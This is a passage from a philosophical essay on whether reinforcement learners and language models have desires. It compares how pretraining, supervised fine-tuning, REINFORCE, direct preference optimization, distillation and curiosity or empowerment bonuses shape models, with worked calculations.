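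One could make this ability to model outcomes a requirement. *Agency as a functional kind* (2026) treats it as the essential property of agency. On desire in particular, *The benefits of rule following* distinguishes organisms that consult explicit representations of what they ought to do from those that react by reflex. It isn't clear which kind the grid learner resembles, since it consults a table before each move.

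Planning is a poor requirement for desire under the reward theory, however. An immobile creature has no actions to plan, yet Schroeder allows that it could want sunny days. The requirement is also hard to state. In *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024) complain that their field struggles to define the difference between learners that use a model and those that do not, although a few precise definitions exist.

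### Agency, intention and moral consideration

Some philosophers and computer scientists attribute states close to desire to simple learners without relying on Schroeder's theory. Butlin holds that an agent must learn to respond selectively to its inputs, through a process sensitive to how its outputs affect later inputs and rewards. The grid learner meets this condition. Bandit programs generally do not, because pulling a lever leaves the situation unchanged. A program that plans with a model its programmers supplied also fails the condition, because it has learned nothing.

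Butlin (2023), in *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency*, concludes that reinforcement learning systems satisfy plausible conditions for minimal agency, and that those which use a model to search forward can do something we may reasonably call acting for reasons. In the grid, R-Max sends the figure right because its model predicts cheese beyond B, whereas the Q-learner does so because that action has a higher value in its table.

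Butlin also holds that all agents in his sense have goals, but this doesn't show that the grid learner desires the cheese. The goal he has in mind is greater reward over the whole run, and he warns that he is not describing what it is for a person to have a goal in mind. His account therefore does not supply the missing representation of cheese. Agency may be neither sufficient nor necessary for desire. The grid learner is an agent that has no desire for the cheese, while the bandit with a coin detector, on the lenient reading, has a desire but isn't an agent.

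Ashton and Franklin (2025), in *Model-Free RL Agents Demonstrate System 1-Like Intentionality*, argue that even learners without a model can act intentionally. They start from the legal philosopher R. A. Duff's definition, on which someone intends an outcome if she wants it, believes that her action might bring it about, and acts because of that belief. A learner rewarded directly for an outcome could be said to want it. Training makes it more likely to take actions that bring the outcome about, and it then acts on what it has learned. Ashton and Franklin concede that this may be "stretching belief too far", since such a learner cannot predict what its actions will do.

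Ashton and Franklin therefore turn to another of Duff's tests, on which people intend an effect if they would regard their action as a failure without it. They suggest that a learner with a value function could be disappointed in this way. When the figure first finds D empty, the grid learner's error is indeed 0 − 0.75 = −0.75. But this number measures only the shortfall in reward, so it cannot show that the learner intended to get the cheese in particular. They end by suggesting that we can perhaps call such learners intentional only if we consider them together with their training environment.

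Their argument does little to support the reward theory, because they assume that having a reward function amounts to wanting something. Their comparison with human habits is also weaker than it looks. They cite the philosopher Markus Schlosser, who holds that habitual actions can be intentional, but only if the person consciously formed a relevant intention at some point. A driver who automatically turns towards work once decided to go that way, whereas the grid learner never decided anything.

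Tomasik (2014), in *Do Artificial Reinforcement-Learning Agents Matter Morally?*, argues that even today's simple learners deserve a tiny amount of moral consideration. In his view, sentience comes in degrees that depend on the number and complexity of the wellbeing-related mental operations a system performs, and reinforcement learning is a simplified version of one such operation. He guesses that a fruit fly matters thousands of times more per learning update than a program does, though he admits that he made up the number. Since a computer can run thousands of updates in the time a fly takes for one, the programs on a student's laptop might together matter about as much as one insect.

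In an earlier essay on the website Reducing Suffering, Tomasik describes a standard pole-balancing program as a small creature that a scientist punishes whenever the pole on its back tips, and punishes massively when the pole falls. Doing this to an animal would be an outrage. The program's reward is 0 when the pole is upright, −1 when it leans and −1,000 when it falls.

Tomasik's conclusion rests mainly on sentience, so it could be true even if these programs want nothing. But his suggestion that researchers replace punishments with rewards is doubtful for the simplest learners. For the bandit, this could amount to shifting the zero point of the reward scale, which changes none of the program's errors or choices, so it is hard to believe that the program would be better off. Tomasik also suggests that wanting may lie in a learner's inclinations to act rather than in the learning signal.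 In the bandit, that would be its tendency to pull the right lever, which takes us back to an action-based theory.

### Whether the theory makes desire too cheap

The reward theory faces a dilemma. If a bandit with a coin detector wants coins, desire seems too easy to have. If it does not, it must lack something other than reward-based learning, and we may wonder how much that learning has to do with desire.

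A defender of the reward theory could accept that the device wants coins. Natural kinds often have very simple members; a droplet, for example, is as much water as a lake is. The claim sounds absurd partly because we associate wanting with urges and longing, which Schroeder regards as common effects of desire and not its essence. The claim also doesn't imply that the device feels anything or that we owe it anything.

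This reply has a problem that is easy to miss in the comparison with water. By Arpaly and Schroeder's own test, a natural kind has to be useful to scientists. Saying that a rat wants cheese helps us predict what it will do in a maze it has never seen, but saying that the device wants coins adds nothing to what we can predict from its update rule. Tomasik similarly argues that we should apply several tests for sentience at once, because somebody can write a trivial program that passes any single simple test. If the same is true of desire, the holistic theory, which counts how many of desire's typical effects a state has, looks better than the reward theory.

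The other reply is that the device doesn't represent coins in the required sense. On this view, a creature must be able to represent things to have desires at all, and reward determines which of those things it desires. A rat may represent both the cheese and the wallpaper, but it wants the cheese because of its reward system. The representation requirement was part of Schroeder's definition in 2004, which counts against the suspicion that it was introduced to exclude bandits.

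I think this is the better reply, but it leaves the reward theory unable to settle most questions about machines without a theory of representation. The standard for representation also has to be high enough to exclude the coin detector and low enough to include rats and babies. Requiring that the reading have some use besides triggering reward would not be enough, because one more line of code could make the device sound a buzzer when the tray is full. A defender would have to require that the reading be available for many purposes, including ones the designers did not foresee. How many is a matter of degree, so there will be borderline cases, machines that neither clearly want something nor clearly don't. The two-armed bandit isn't one of them, because it has no representation of a coin to use for anything.

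## Which training signals count as reward

The reward was easy to identify in the examples so far, because each program's designers had chosen a number and called it the reward. Most of what changes a language model is feedback with another name, such as a label, an error or a comparison between two answers. The reward theory needs a test for reward that doesn't depend on the name, because what a machine wants can't depend on what its engineers call the feedback.

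*The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback* (Lambert, Gilbert and Zick, 2023) traces the word "reward" to the psychology of animal learning, where it meant a scale of how good an action is. It also quotes the computer scientists Singh, Lewis and Barto, who hold that a machine's rewards correspond to those that evolution has built into animals because they matter for reproduction. This history suggests several possible tests for whether a training signal counts as reward. The signal might have to be a single number that evaluates what the learner did, or it might have to indicate how good an output was without revealing which output was correct. It might have to depend on the output's effects, or the learner might have to compare the signal with what it expected.

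### Labels and scores

A training signal can be a single number without counting as reward. In supervised learning, a program learns from examples that come with the correct answers, and a formula called the *loss* turns its output and the correct answer into a number that training lowers. *An Invitation to Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Jaeger and Geiger, 2023) presents reward as a generalization of the loss. Using a loss requires knowing the correct answer and having a smooth formula, while using a reward requires only a measurement, such as how long a piece of code takes to run.

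Jaeger and Geiger show how similar learning from labels is to learning from rewards by training an image classifier both ways. The program had to sort small pictures into ten categories. In the usual method, it learned from the correct labels. In the other, it learned to predict a reward for each category, which was 1 for the correct category and 0 for the other nine. Little more than the loss formula had to change, and accuracy was about the same, at 95.1% with labels and 95.4% with rewards. It would be strange if only the program trained on rewards wanted to classify pictures correctly, since the ten rewards contain the same information as the label.

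Juan, the beginner at the dance, gets less information than that. His partner smiles at the step he took, but he can't tell from her smile whether another step would have pleased her more. A learner in his position gets a reward only for what it did, so it has to try things out. Whether feedback is limited in this way is a better test of reward than whether it is a single number, though the test is weaker when there are few options. If there are only two possible answers and one must be right, a reward of 0 for one identifies the other as correct.

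### How a label and a reward change a model

Suppose that a language model receives a question, x, with only one correct answer, y*. Let π(y|x) be the probability that the model gives the answer y. Training changes the model's weights by following a *gradient* (the symbol is ∇), which indicates how a small change in each weight would affect some quantity. Supervised training follows

∇log π(y*|x)

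and so makes the correct answer more probable. The simplest reinforcement learning method for policies, REINFORCE, lets the model give an answer y of its own, obtains a reward R for it, and follows

R · ∇log π(y|x)

Suppose that R is 1 for the correct answer and 0 for all others. Wrong answers then produce no change, and the model gives the correct one with probability π(y*|x). So the average change is

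π(y*|x) · ∇log π(y*|x)

This is the supervised gradient times the probability that the model was right.

Suppose that probability is 0.2. A model computes a raw score, or *logit*, for each possible answer and then converts these scores into probabilities. If the logit of the correct answer rises slightly, log π(y*|x) rises by 1 − 0.2 = 0.8 times as much, so the supervised gradient on this logit is 0.8. The reinforcement learner has the same gradient on the one attempt in five when it is right and a gradient of zero on the other four, so its average gradient is 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16.

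The gap between 0.8 and 0.16 is a difference of degree, because engineers can close it. In *Training Foundation Models with a Single Algorithm*, Song, Zhang and colleagues (2026) use a method in which the model answers each question several times, and each correct answer counts for more when few of the attempts were correct. The average gradient is then the supervised gradient multiplied by the probability that at least one attempt is correct. With one attempt, the figure is 0.16. With eight, it is 0.8 × (1 − 0.8⁸), or about 0.67, and with more attempts it approaches 0.8. Allowing eight attempts instead of one makes the figure about four times as large, but that is no reason to conclude that the model wants to be right four times as much.

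Song and colleagues argue that the usual stages of training are a single learning process applied to different data. Their program gives every token (a word or part of a word) a weight, and the stages differ only in these weights. Tokens from web text have a weight of 1, tokens in wrong answers have a weight of 0, and tokens in correct answers have a weight that depends on the success rate. In a test with a small model that learned reasoning puzzles, mixing the kinds of data gave better results than separate stages with the same amount of computing. This is awkward for the reward theory because, if one rule covers all of training, it seems arbitrary to claim that a model can acquire desires from one kind of data and not from another.

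The reply is that the weights depend on different things. A sentence from the web has a weight of 1 regardless of its quality or what the model would have written instead, while an answer's weight depends on whether it succeeded. The two methods also differ when a question has several correct answers, because a label picks out one of them, whereas REINFORCE strengthens each in proportion to how often the model already gives it. If the model answers "Paris" three times as often as "It's Paris", the reward raises the logit of "Paris" three times as much. So reward acts on what the learner is already disposed to do, which is how Schroeder describes a positive learning signal.

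Under this reply, the boundary becomes unclear when a model learns from another model's successful answers. In the framework of Song and colleagues, a model can do this in the same way as it learns from its own. The weights still depend on success, but the reward no longer strengthens dispositions that led the learner to succeed, because another model produced the answers.

### Whether there must be an expectation

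Dopamine neurons signal the difference between a reward and what the animal expected, but requiring a similar comparison in machines would sort training methods wrongly. Supervised training would meet the requirement, because it always compares the right answer with the program's own prediction. In the example above, the supervised gradient on the correct answer's logit is 1 − 0.2, which is also the prediction error of a learner that expected a reward of 0.2 and got 1. REINFORCE in its simplest form would fail the requirement, because it multiplies the gradient by the raw reward.

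Adding an expectation to REINFORCE also doesn't change what the model learns on average. Suppose the program subtracts the expected reward, 0.2, from each reward. The multiplier is then 0.8 for a correct answer and −0.2 for a wrong one. Correct answers contribute 0.2 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.128 to the average gradient on the correct answer's logit. A wrong answer gives a gradient of −0.2 on that logit, which the negative multiplier turns into +0.04. Wrong answers occur 80% of the time, so they contribute 0.032, and the total is 0.16, as before.

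The expectation matters for Pober's theory, which identifies desire with a state of the learner that predicts reward. But the expectation cannot be what separates reward from other kinds of feedback.

### Outputs that change later inputs

The gradients are so similar because the answer to one question doesn't affect the next question. Benhamou (2019), in *Similarities between policy gradient methods in reinforcement learning and supervised learning*, proves that policy-gradient training is a form of supervised learning in which rewards replace the correct labels. He still considers it a fundamental difference that, in reinforcement learning, a decision may influence the situation the learner faces next.

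Butlin bases his account of agency on this difference, and his main examples are AlexNet and DQN. AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, learned to sort pictures into 1,000 categories. After each picture it received the correct label, and its answer had no effect on which picture came next. DQN learned to play Atari games from the pixels on the screen and received only the change in its score. An action may leave the score unchanged but be necessary to reach a position where high scores are possible. DQN's training can credit the action for this, but AlexNet's cannot. Butlin concludes that only reinforcement learning is sensitive to *instrumental value*, the value that an output has because of what it makes possible later.

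A supervised program could still copy what a reinforcement learner does. The learner from the last section gives up a crumb for a piece of cheese two moves away. Engineers could record its moves (right from A, down from B) and use them as labels to train a second program, which would then move identically. For Butlin, the copy is not an agent, because the value of the cheese explains the copy's behaviour only by explaining where the labels came from.

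The same conclusion about the copy follows more simply from the reward theory, because the copy never received a reward. The two programs would also behave differently if the cheese disappeared. The original would switch to the crumb after several unrewarded trips, but the copy would keep going to the empty square until somebody changed its labels.

Language models are harder to place. In pretraining, a model's prediction has no effect on the text that follows, so Butlin denies that models with only this training are agents. When such a model is in use, each word it produces becomes part of its next input, but it has not learned to choose words for their effect on that input. Feedback training changes this, at least within an answer, because each word affects the next and the reward depends on the whole answer. Engineers nevertheless treat the whole answer as one action, so the training involves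 one step if we count answers and hundreds if we count words. The ambiguity disappears when developers train models as agents that run a program, read its output and decide what to do next.

Butlin offers his condition as a test for agency, and it is too strict as a test for reward. A learner can receive rewards even when its actions don't affect its later inputs. A rat that gets one choice between two levers each day learns from reward in Schroeder's sense, even if nothing it does today affects tomorrow's choice. The reward theory requires only that the feedback evaluate something the learner itself did and strengthen or weaken the dispositions behind it.

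### Direct preference optimization

Many developers do part of their feedback training offline, on stored pairs of better and worse answers. The best-known method of this kind comes from Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, who describe it as "RL-free". They nevertheless derive it from the usual aim of feedback training, which is to earn a high reward without moving far from a reference model, usually the model as it was before this stage:

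maximize E[r(x,y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here E[r(x,y)] is the average reward for the model's answers. KL measures how far the model's probabilities have moved from those of the reference model, π_ref, and β sets the price of moving. The best possible model for a given reward has an exact formula:

π(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x,y)/β) / Z(x)

In other words, each answer keeps its old probability, multiplied by a factor that grows with its reward. Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving for the reward gives

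r(x,y) = β log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) + β log Z(x)

If a model is optimal for some reward, we can work out that reward from the model's probabilities, apart from a constant that is the same for every answer to a given prompt.

The constant drops out when people compare two answers. Developers usually assume that the chance of people preferring one answer depends only on the difference between the two rewards, d. They turn this difference into a probability with the function σ(d) = 1/(1 + e^(−d)). Rafailov and colleagues substitute the formula for the reward and obtain a loss that mentions only the two models. For a preferred answer y_w and a rejected answer y_l, the loss is

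−log σ(β log(π(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_w|x)) − β log(π(y_l|x)/π_ref(y_l|x)))

Suppose that the reference model gives each of two answers half of the time, that people prefer the first answer in 80% of comparisons, and that β is 1. The rewards then have to differ by log 4, or 1.39, and the optimal model gives the first answer with probability 0.8. β log(π/π_ref) is log(0.8/0.5) = 0.47 for the first answer and log(0.2/0.5) = −0.92 for the second. These values differ by 1.39, the same as the rewards, although no program computed a reward.

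Each pair in the data pushes the model with a strength that depends on how badly the model's implied ranking fits people's choice. At the start, the implied chance that people prefer the first answer is 0.5, so every pair has a strength of 0.5. At the optimum, the implied chance is 0.8, so pairs in which people chose the first answer have a strength of 1 − 0.8 = 0.2, and pairs in which they chose the second have a strength of 0.8. The first kind of pair is four times as common, so the pushes cancel and learning stops. The strength closely resembles a prediction error, with people's choice as the outcome.

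### Whether the implicit reward is a desire

Engineers call β log(π/π_ref) the *implicit reward*. According to *Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards* (2024), developers obtain an implicit reward model once optimization is complete. A reward theorist might therefore suspect that the trained model has a desire hidden in its weights, even though it received no reward during training.

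This suspicion is hard to defend. The implicit reward is a ratio between two models, and the finished model contains neither the reference model's probabilities nor β. We could calculate the same ratio for any model before and after any change. If developers trained a model further on cookbooks, recipes would become more probable and have a positive implicit reward, but this wouldn't show that the model wanted to write recipes. During training, the implicit reward works like the stored estimate in Tan's program. It is the prediction that the verdict corrects, so it can only reduce the effect of a verdict that the model already fits.

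Whether the verdicts count as reward depends mostly on who wrote the answers. In the procedure that Rafailov and colleagues recommend, the model itself first gives two answers, somebody prefers one of them, and training later strengthens the model's tendency to give that answer relative to the other. This is close to ordinary reinforcement with a delay. But developers often use answers from other models. Lambert reports that for Olmo 3 and SmolLM 3, two open models from 2025, the preferred answers came from a version of Alibaba's Qwen 3 with 32 billion weights and the rejected ones from a version with 0.6 billion. A model trained on such pairs learns from other models' good and bad answers rather than its own.

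In practice, the method also often makes both answers less probable, although it lowers the probability of the rejected one more. Lambert notes that the lost probability may go to answers that appear nowhere in the data. A reward in the technical sense makes the learner more likely to repeat what it did, but this method may make the learner less likely to produce even the answer that people liked.

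### Two models that behave alike

Two language models that start out the same could plausibly end up answering almost every question in the same way, even if developers train one by reinforcement learning with a reward model and the other by direct preference optimization on stored preference pairs. Lambert describes the results of direct preference optimization as only slightly behind those of reinforcement learning in controlled comparisons.

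On an action-based theory, the two models want the same things or both want nothing, because they have the same dispositions. On Schroeder's theory, the first model could get a desire from this stage only together with its reward model, and the second has no reward model, only a file of past judgments. On Pober's theory, the first might have a desire if its training used a critic, but the second was trained on stored pairs, without a critic.

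So the two models could differ in desire even though they behave alike, as two key-fetching agents could. The difference would depend on the models' current organization rather than their histories, because Schroeder defines a standing desire by how a creature is organized now. During training, the first model will change in response to whatever it says next, while the second won't change in response to its own answers until somebody collects new pairs. If the developers swapped the two training programs, the difference in desire would reverse, even though no weight in either network had changed.

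That result sounds odd, but much less so if we think of the training program as part of the learner. A person who lost her reward system would also keep her knowledge and many of her habits, and Schroeder would say that she had lost her desires. The result is more troubling if we think of the training program as a tool that engineers apply to the model from outside, because then what the model wants depends on which tool is connected to it.

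### Predicting the next word

Most of a language model's training consists of predicting text, which also produces an error signal. If that signal counted as reward, pretraining would be a very large source of desires.

The training signal in pretraining is closer to the action prediction error in mice, which strengthens a response whether or not it was rewarded. Pretraining likewise makes a model more likely to produce whatever word came next, whether or not that word was correct. If each of these updates were a reward, the model would want every text in its training data to continue exactly as it did, including the lies and misprints.

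Someone could answer that the model wants only one thing, to predict accurately. The loss is lower when a prediction is better, so it does evaluate the model's output, and Jaeger and Geiger mention that any supervised problem can be turned into a reinforcement learning problem by using rewards that match the loss. But this would make desire far too common. Every program that learns improves by some measure, so a spam filter would want to identify spam, and a program that draws a line through a set of points would want the line to pass close to them. The model also lacks what Schroeder's definition requires, because no representation of its own accuracy triggers the correction. Code outside the network compares the prediction with the text. (Some engineers do give a learner extra reward for situations that it predicts badly, but the error then serves as R, and the learner has to act to obtain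 it.)

### Desires as predictions

Some neuroscientists and philosophers would reject the contrast between prediction and reward. On *predictive processing* accounts, the brain constantly predicts its sensory input and reduces the error, either by revising the prediction or by acting so that the input matches it. Critics ask why such a creature wouldn't stay forever in a dark room, where its predictions would never fail.

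The answer depends on the version of the theory. *Predictive Minds Can Be Humean Minds*, by Junker, Bruineberg and Grünbaum, distinguishes two versions that other writers tend to treat as one. On the *optimistic* version, a creature stubbornly predicts things that are good for it, such as a full stomach. In the dark room it gets hungry, the prediction fails, and the only way to reduce the error is to go out and eat. The philosopher Andy Clark defends this approach and treats desires as a kind of prediction.

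Colin Klein objects that the predictions have to resist revision in some cases and change readily in others. If they didn't resist revision, a thirsty person with no water would stop predicting that she will drink. But if she learns that the tap water is contaminated, she should stop predicting that she will drink it. It is easier to say that her beliefs about the water changed and her desires changed with them.

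If the optimistic version were true, the brain would have no separate reward signal, and Schroeder would be wrong that the reward system's essence is to produce one. Pober's theory places desire in a prediction that a thing will be rewarding, not that it will happen, so it is not a compromise.

On the other version, which Junker and colleagues call *preference* predictive processing, a creature scores its possible plans by how well they would reduce its uncertainty and lead to outcomes it prefers. The standard computer models store preferred outcomes in one table and beliefs about the environment in others. In one of Junker and colleagues' examples, an agent that prefers to see red finds only blue wherever it goes. It learns to expect blue but still prefers red. They conclude that the preferred outcomes have all the functional characteristics of desires.

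On the reward theory, the agent's preference for red isn't a desire, because the agent doesn't learn from it. When the agent sees red, it updates its beliefs about where red is, as it would for blue, but seeing red doesn't make it more likely to repeat what it did. It may well go back to red places, but only because it plans using its table of preferences. The theories of desire therefore disagree about this agent even though its workings are completely known. Most people would probably side with Junker and colleagues, since the agent has a stable goal and uses its beliefs to pursue it. The agent therefore counts against the claim that learning from reward is necessary for desire.

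A language model in pretraining fits neither version. The text is fixed, so the model can reduce its error only by revising its predictions, not by changing the text. It has no expectation that resists revision, such as an expectation of a full stomach, and no table of preferred outcomes.

### Training methods in 2025 and 2026

Developers now combine so many kinds of feedback that it is often unclear how much of a model's behaviour comes from reward. DeepSeek's recipe for R1, as Lambert describes it, began with supervised training on more than 100,000 examples of reasoning, followed by a long stage of reinforcement learning. DeepSeek then did supervised training on about 800,000 examples, made up of the resulting model's better answers and similar data, and finished with more reinforcement learning. The second supervised stage used the same formula as any other, but its examples had been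 selected for success. If the test for reward-based learning is whether training depends on an evaluation of what the learner did, then a model that learns from its own filtered answers passes it too.

Several developers now use *on-policy distillation* to pass the skills of specialist models to a final model. The final model writes its own answer, and for each word a specialist, called its teacher, supplies the probability it would have given to every possible word at that point. Training then moves the final model's probabilities towards the teacher's. According to Lambert, Nvidia used two rounds of this for Nemotron 3 Ultra, with more than ten specialists, and the developers of GLM-5 used it after three stages of reinforcement learning.

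| Method | What the feedback consists of | Whose output it concerns | Do outputs change later inputs during training? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | The actual next word | Other people's | No |
| Supervised fine-tuning | A good answer | Usually people's or other models' | No |
| Reinforcement learning | A score | The model's own | Yes, within an answer and, for agents, between steps |
| Direct preference optimization | Which of two answers is better | The model's own or other models' | No |
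| On-policy distillation | A teacher's probabilities for each word | The model's own | Yes, within an answer |

Distillation is hard to classify because it concerns the model's own output but gives the model something like the right answer. A teacher's probabilities show only how likely the teacher was to choose a word, not whether the word was good. In this respect the final model resembles the program that copied the moves of the cheese-seeking learner. On the reward theory, behaviour can spread from one network to another without the desires that produced it.

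In a variant called self-distillation, the correction comes from the model itself. Lambert describes how Cursor, which makes a programming tool, used it to train its model Composer 2.5. A judging model checked the answers for common bugs and inserted a written hint where it found one. Training then moved the model towards what it would have written with the hint. The hint is not a number, so this feedback would fail the most obvious test for a reward. But if the judge and the learner are the same model, the model's own representation of a mistake produces the correction. That is closer to Schroeder's definition than a reward from a separate network is, though it looks more like an aversion to bugs than a desire for working code.

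## Curiosity, novelty and empowerment bonuses compared with appetites

Many tasks give reward so rarely that a program acting at random never finds any. In the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, even a perfect player takes hundreds of steps between rewards. Engineers therefore often add a bonus, i, that the program calculates from its own experience. The program then learns from r = e + i, where e is the reward from the game. On the original reward theory, most game-playing programs have no desires because their reward comes from outside, so a reward that comes from inside might give them desires.

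### Bonuses for novelty

The simplest bonus depends on how often the learner has been in a situation. A program in a grid can keep a count, n, for each square and give itself a bonus of 1/√n. The first visit brings a bonus of 1, the fourth 0.5 and the hundredth 0.1. Counting doesn't work for a program that sees images, because it rarely sees exactly the same image twice.

Pathak, Agrawal and colleagues (2017), in *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction*, used the learner's prediction errors instead. An agent that tried to predict every pixel would always find leaves in a breeze surprising, although they make no difference to it. So they trained one network to work out, from the images before and after an action, which action the agent took. The features that this network learns, φ, track what the agent can affect and have no need to track the leaves. A second network predicts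 the features of the next situation, s′, and the bonus grows with its error:

i = (η/2) · ‖φ̂(s′) − φ(s′)‖²

Here φ̂(s′) is the prediction and η sets the size of the bonus. Suppose η is 1 and there is one feature, with a value of 3. If the network predicts 1, the bonus is 2. If training then moves the prediction to 2, the bonus falls to 0.5.

Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, trained agents on such bonuses alone in 54 environments, most of them Atari games. Agents with features of Pathak's kind outscored a randomly acting agent in 75% of the Atari games, though they were never rewarded for scoring. One likely reason is that game designers also try to keep showing players something new. The researchers hid the end of each game from the agents, so dying was bad for them only because it returned them to the beginning, which they could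 already predict.

### The noisy television

An agent rewarded for its prediction errors will be drawn to anything it can never predict. The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber gave the example of a television showing white noise, where every picture is new and learning never helps predict the next one. Burda and colleagues tested a version of this by putting a television in a maze and giving agents an action that changed the channel at random. The agents took far longer to learn to reach the goal, though some eventually reached it every time. Features that ignore things the agent doesn't control, such as moving leaves, don't help here because the agent itself changes the channel.

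Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, avoided the problem by giving the agent something else to predict. One network, with random weights that never change, turns each image into a list of arbitrary numbers. A second network learns to predict these numbers, and its error is the bonus. The correct numbers for a given image never change, and the error tends to be larger for unfamiliar images.

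In 2018, random network distillation averaged 8,152 points on Montezuma's Revenge, compared with 2,497 for the same learner without a bonus and 4,753 for the average human. It was the first method to beat the average human on this game without demonstrations or access to the game's internal state. An agent that got its bonus for failing to predict the next observation scored only 400 and kept moving back and forth between two rooms. The game sometimes repeated the agent's last move at random, so near a doorway the agent could never predict which room it would be in next. *Fine-tuning Reinforcement Learning Models is Secretly a Forgetting Mitigation Problem* (2024) still used random network distillation on the game.

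### Empowerment

Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), in *Empowerment*, ask whether it is better to own a corkscrew or not. Most people would say yes, even with no bottle to open, because a corkscrew gives them more options. *Empowerment* measures options of this kind. It is the *channel capacity* from an agent's actions to what it senses later, a quantity that engineers use for the most information a noisy line can carry:

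E(s) = max I(A; S′ | s)

I is the information, in bits, that the later sensor state S′ carries about the action A when the agent starts in situation s. Empowerment, E, is the maximum of I over all the ways of choosing actions, so it depends on what the agent could do, not on what it does. If every action has a definite result, E is the base-2 logarithm of the number of different states the agent can reach.

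If an agent in a grid can move north, south, east or west or stay where it is, it can reach five states in one step from an open cell, so its empowerment there is log₂ 5 ≈ 2.32 bits. In a corner, walls block two of the moves, so it can reach only three states and its empowerment is log₂ 3 ≈ 1.58 bits. Empowerment calculated over more steps reflects more of the surroundings. In a maze that Salge and colleagues describe, empowerment over five steps ranges from 3.46 to 5.52 bits, or 11 to 46 reachable cells. A box that the agent can push raises the empowerment of nearby cells, but only if the agent can sense where the box is.

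Empowerment does not encourage exploration, because an agent with plenty of options has no reason to leave, however little it knows about the rest of the world. *Accelerating Empowerment Computation with UCT Tree Search* (2018) describes an agent that calculates the empowerment of each situation it could be in next and moves to the one with the highest. Such an agent need not learn from these values, so on the reward theory it doesn't want options, just as the agent with a table of preferences doesn't want to see red. It could want options only if empowerment also served as a reward in its training.

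### Bonuses for language models

Since 2025, researchers have used similar bonuses to train language models, which tend to fall into repetitive ways of reasoning when they get reward only for correct answers. *CDE* (2025) gives a model a bonus for answers that it found surprising. The bonus can't exceed a fixed fraction of the ordinary reward, because otherwise the model could get more reward by writing surprising nonsense. *Count Counts* (2025) uses a small extra network to estimate how often the model has reasoned in a similar way before, and reports clear gains over strong alternatives. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) gives a bonus for improbable steps in the reasoning, with a penalty to keep a few extremely improbable words from dominating the bonus.

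The survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) warns that a model can raise some of these novelty scores by producing incoherent text, a version of the noisy television problem in which the model generates the noise itself.

Some intrinsic rewards encourage confidence rather than surprise. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models under Data Scarcity* (2026), a method called Intuitor uses the model's own confidence as its only reward. Researchers call both kinds of reward intrinsic, so the word describes where a reward comes from rather than what it is for.

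*Curiosity Driven Knowledge Retrieval for Mobile Agents* (2026) describes an agent that operates a phone. When the agent is uncertain in an unfamiliar app, it looks up information and writes itself a card about the app. Curiosity here is not a reward, and the reward theory would not count it as a desire to know, because nothing reinforces the looking up. Yet this behavior seems closer to what a curious person does than any of the bonuses.

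### Intrinsic motivation and intrinsic desire

Psychologists call behaviour intrinsically motivated when someone does it for its own sake, and *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning* (Chentanez, Barto and Singh, 2004) brought the term into machine learning. Philosophers define an intrinsic desire in nearly the same words, but they contrast it with wanting something as a means to something else. Machine learning researchers instead contrast intrinsic rewards, which encourage behaviour such as exploration and play, with extrinsic rewards, which define the task.

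A dog that sits for a biscuit is extrinsically motivated to sit, but it wants the biscuit intrinsically. On the reward theory, a learner wants whatever it constitutes as a reward for its own sake, whether engineers call that reward extrinsic or intrinsic. Engineers may add a curiosity bonus only to get a higher score, but the learner would get the same bonus if there were no score. So if it wants novelty, it doesn't want it as a means to a higher score.

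Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, also reject the idea that intrinsic rewards are internal and extrinsic ones external, because an animal's reward signals always arise inside the animal, even when the reward is food. In *Intrinsically Motivated Machines*, Barto, Singh and Lewis conclude that no feature sharply separates the two kinds of signal.

### What a curious learner would want

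A curiosity bonus meets Schroeder's condition better than a designer's score does, because the learner's own representations help to produce the learning signal. Pathak and colleagues describe their agent as having two parts, one that generates the reward and one that chooses actions. The bonus depends on features the agent has learned, which can misrepresent its surroundings.

It is hard to say what an agent with a novelty bonus wants. A new room brings a bonus on the first visit and almost none on the hundredth. The familiar room no longer counts as a reward, whereas juice still does even when a monkey fully expects it. If the agent wanted the room, satisfying that desire would make it disappear. The agent also couldn't have wanted the room before it could represent it.

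Newness is a better candidate, since it is what all the rewarding rooms have in common. The prediction error would then represent newness, and the television would fool the agent, much as a grimace could fool Juan if he took it for a smile. But it is just as reasonable to say that the agent wants whatever it can't predict, in which case it wants the television. Engineers call the television a trap because they wanted the agent to explore, but their aim doesn't show what the agent wants.

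Another possibility is that the agent wants to learn. Schmidhuber proposed giving reward for improvements in prediction instead of for errors. Suppose that each visit to a room halves the error there, while the error at the television stays at 1:

| Visit | Error in the room | Error at the television | Improvement in the room | Improvement at the television |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | – | – |
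| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 1 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.125 | 1 | 0.125 | 0 |

An agent rewarded for its prediction errors keeps watching a television that shows random noise, while an agent rewarded for improving its predictions loses interest. This difference is a good reason to attribute different desires to them. The second agent comes closer to wanting to learn, though Pathak and colleagues knew of no practical way to measure learning progress in large environments.

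The improvement bonus rewards all learning alike, so even that agent's state is closer to restlessness than to curiosity about anything in particular. People, however, can want the answer to a specific question. Learning the capital of Peru would not satisfy a woman who wonders whether her lost brother is alive.

### How appetites differ

Hunger always has the same sort of object, food, and it stops when a person has had enough. Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, explain both facts with a setpoint model of bodily needs, like the one that Juechems and Summerfield describe. The *drive*, D, measures how far the body is from its setpoints, and a reward is the amount by which an outcome, K, reduces the drive from the current bodily state, H:

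r = D(H) − D(H + K)

They make the drive D rise more steeply as distance from the setpoint grows. For a single need, one version of their formula is the square of the distance. Suppose a person is 5 units short of energy and a bite of bread provides 1. The bite lowers the drive from 25 to 16, so it is worth 9. When she is only 1 unit short, the same bite is worth 1. At the setpoint, another bite raises the drive from 0 to 1, so it is worth −1 and acts as a punishment.

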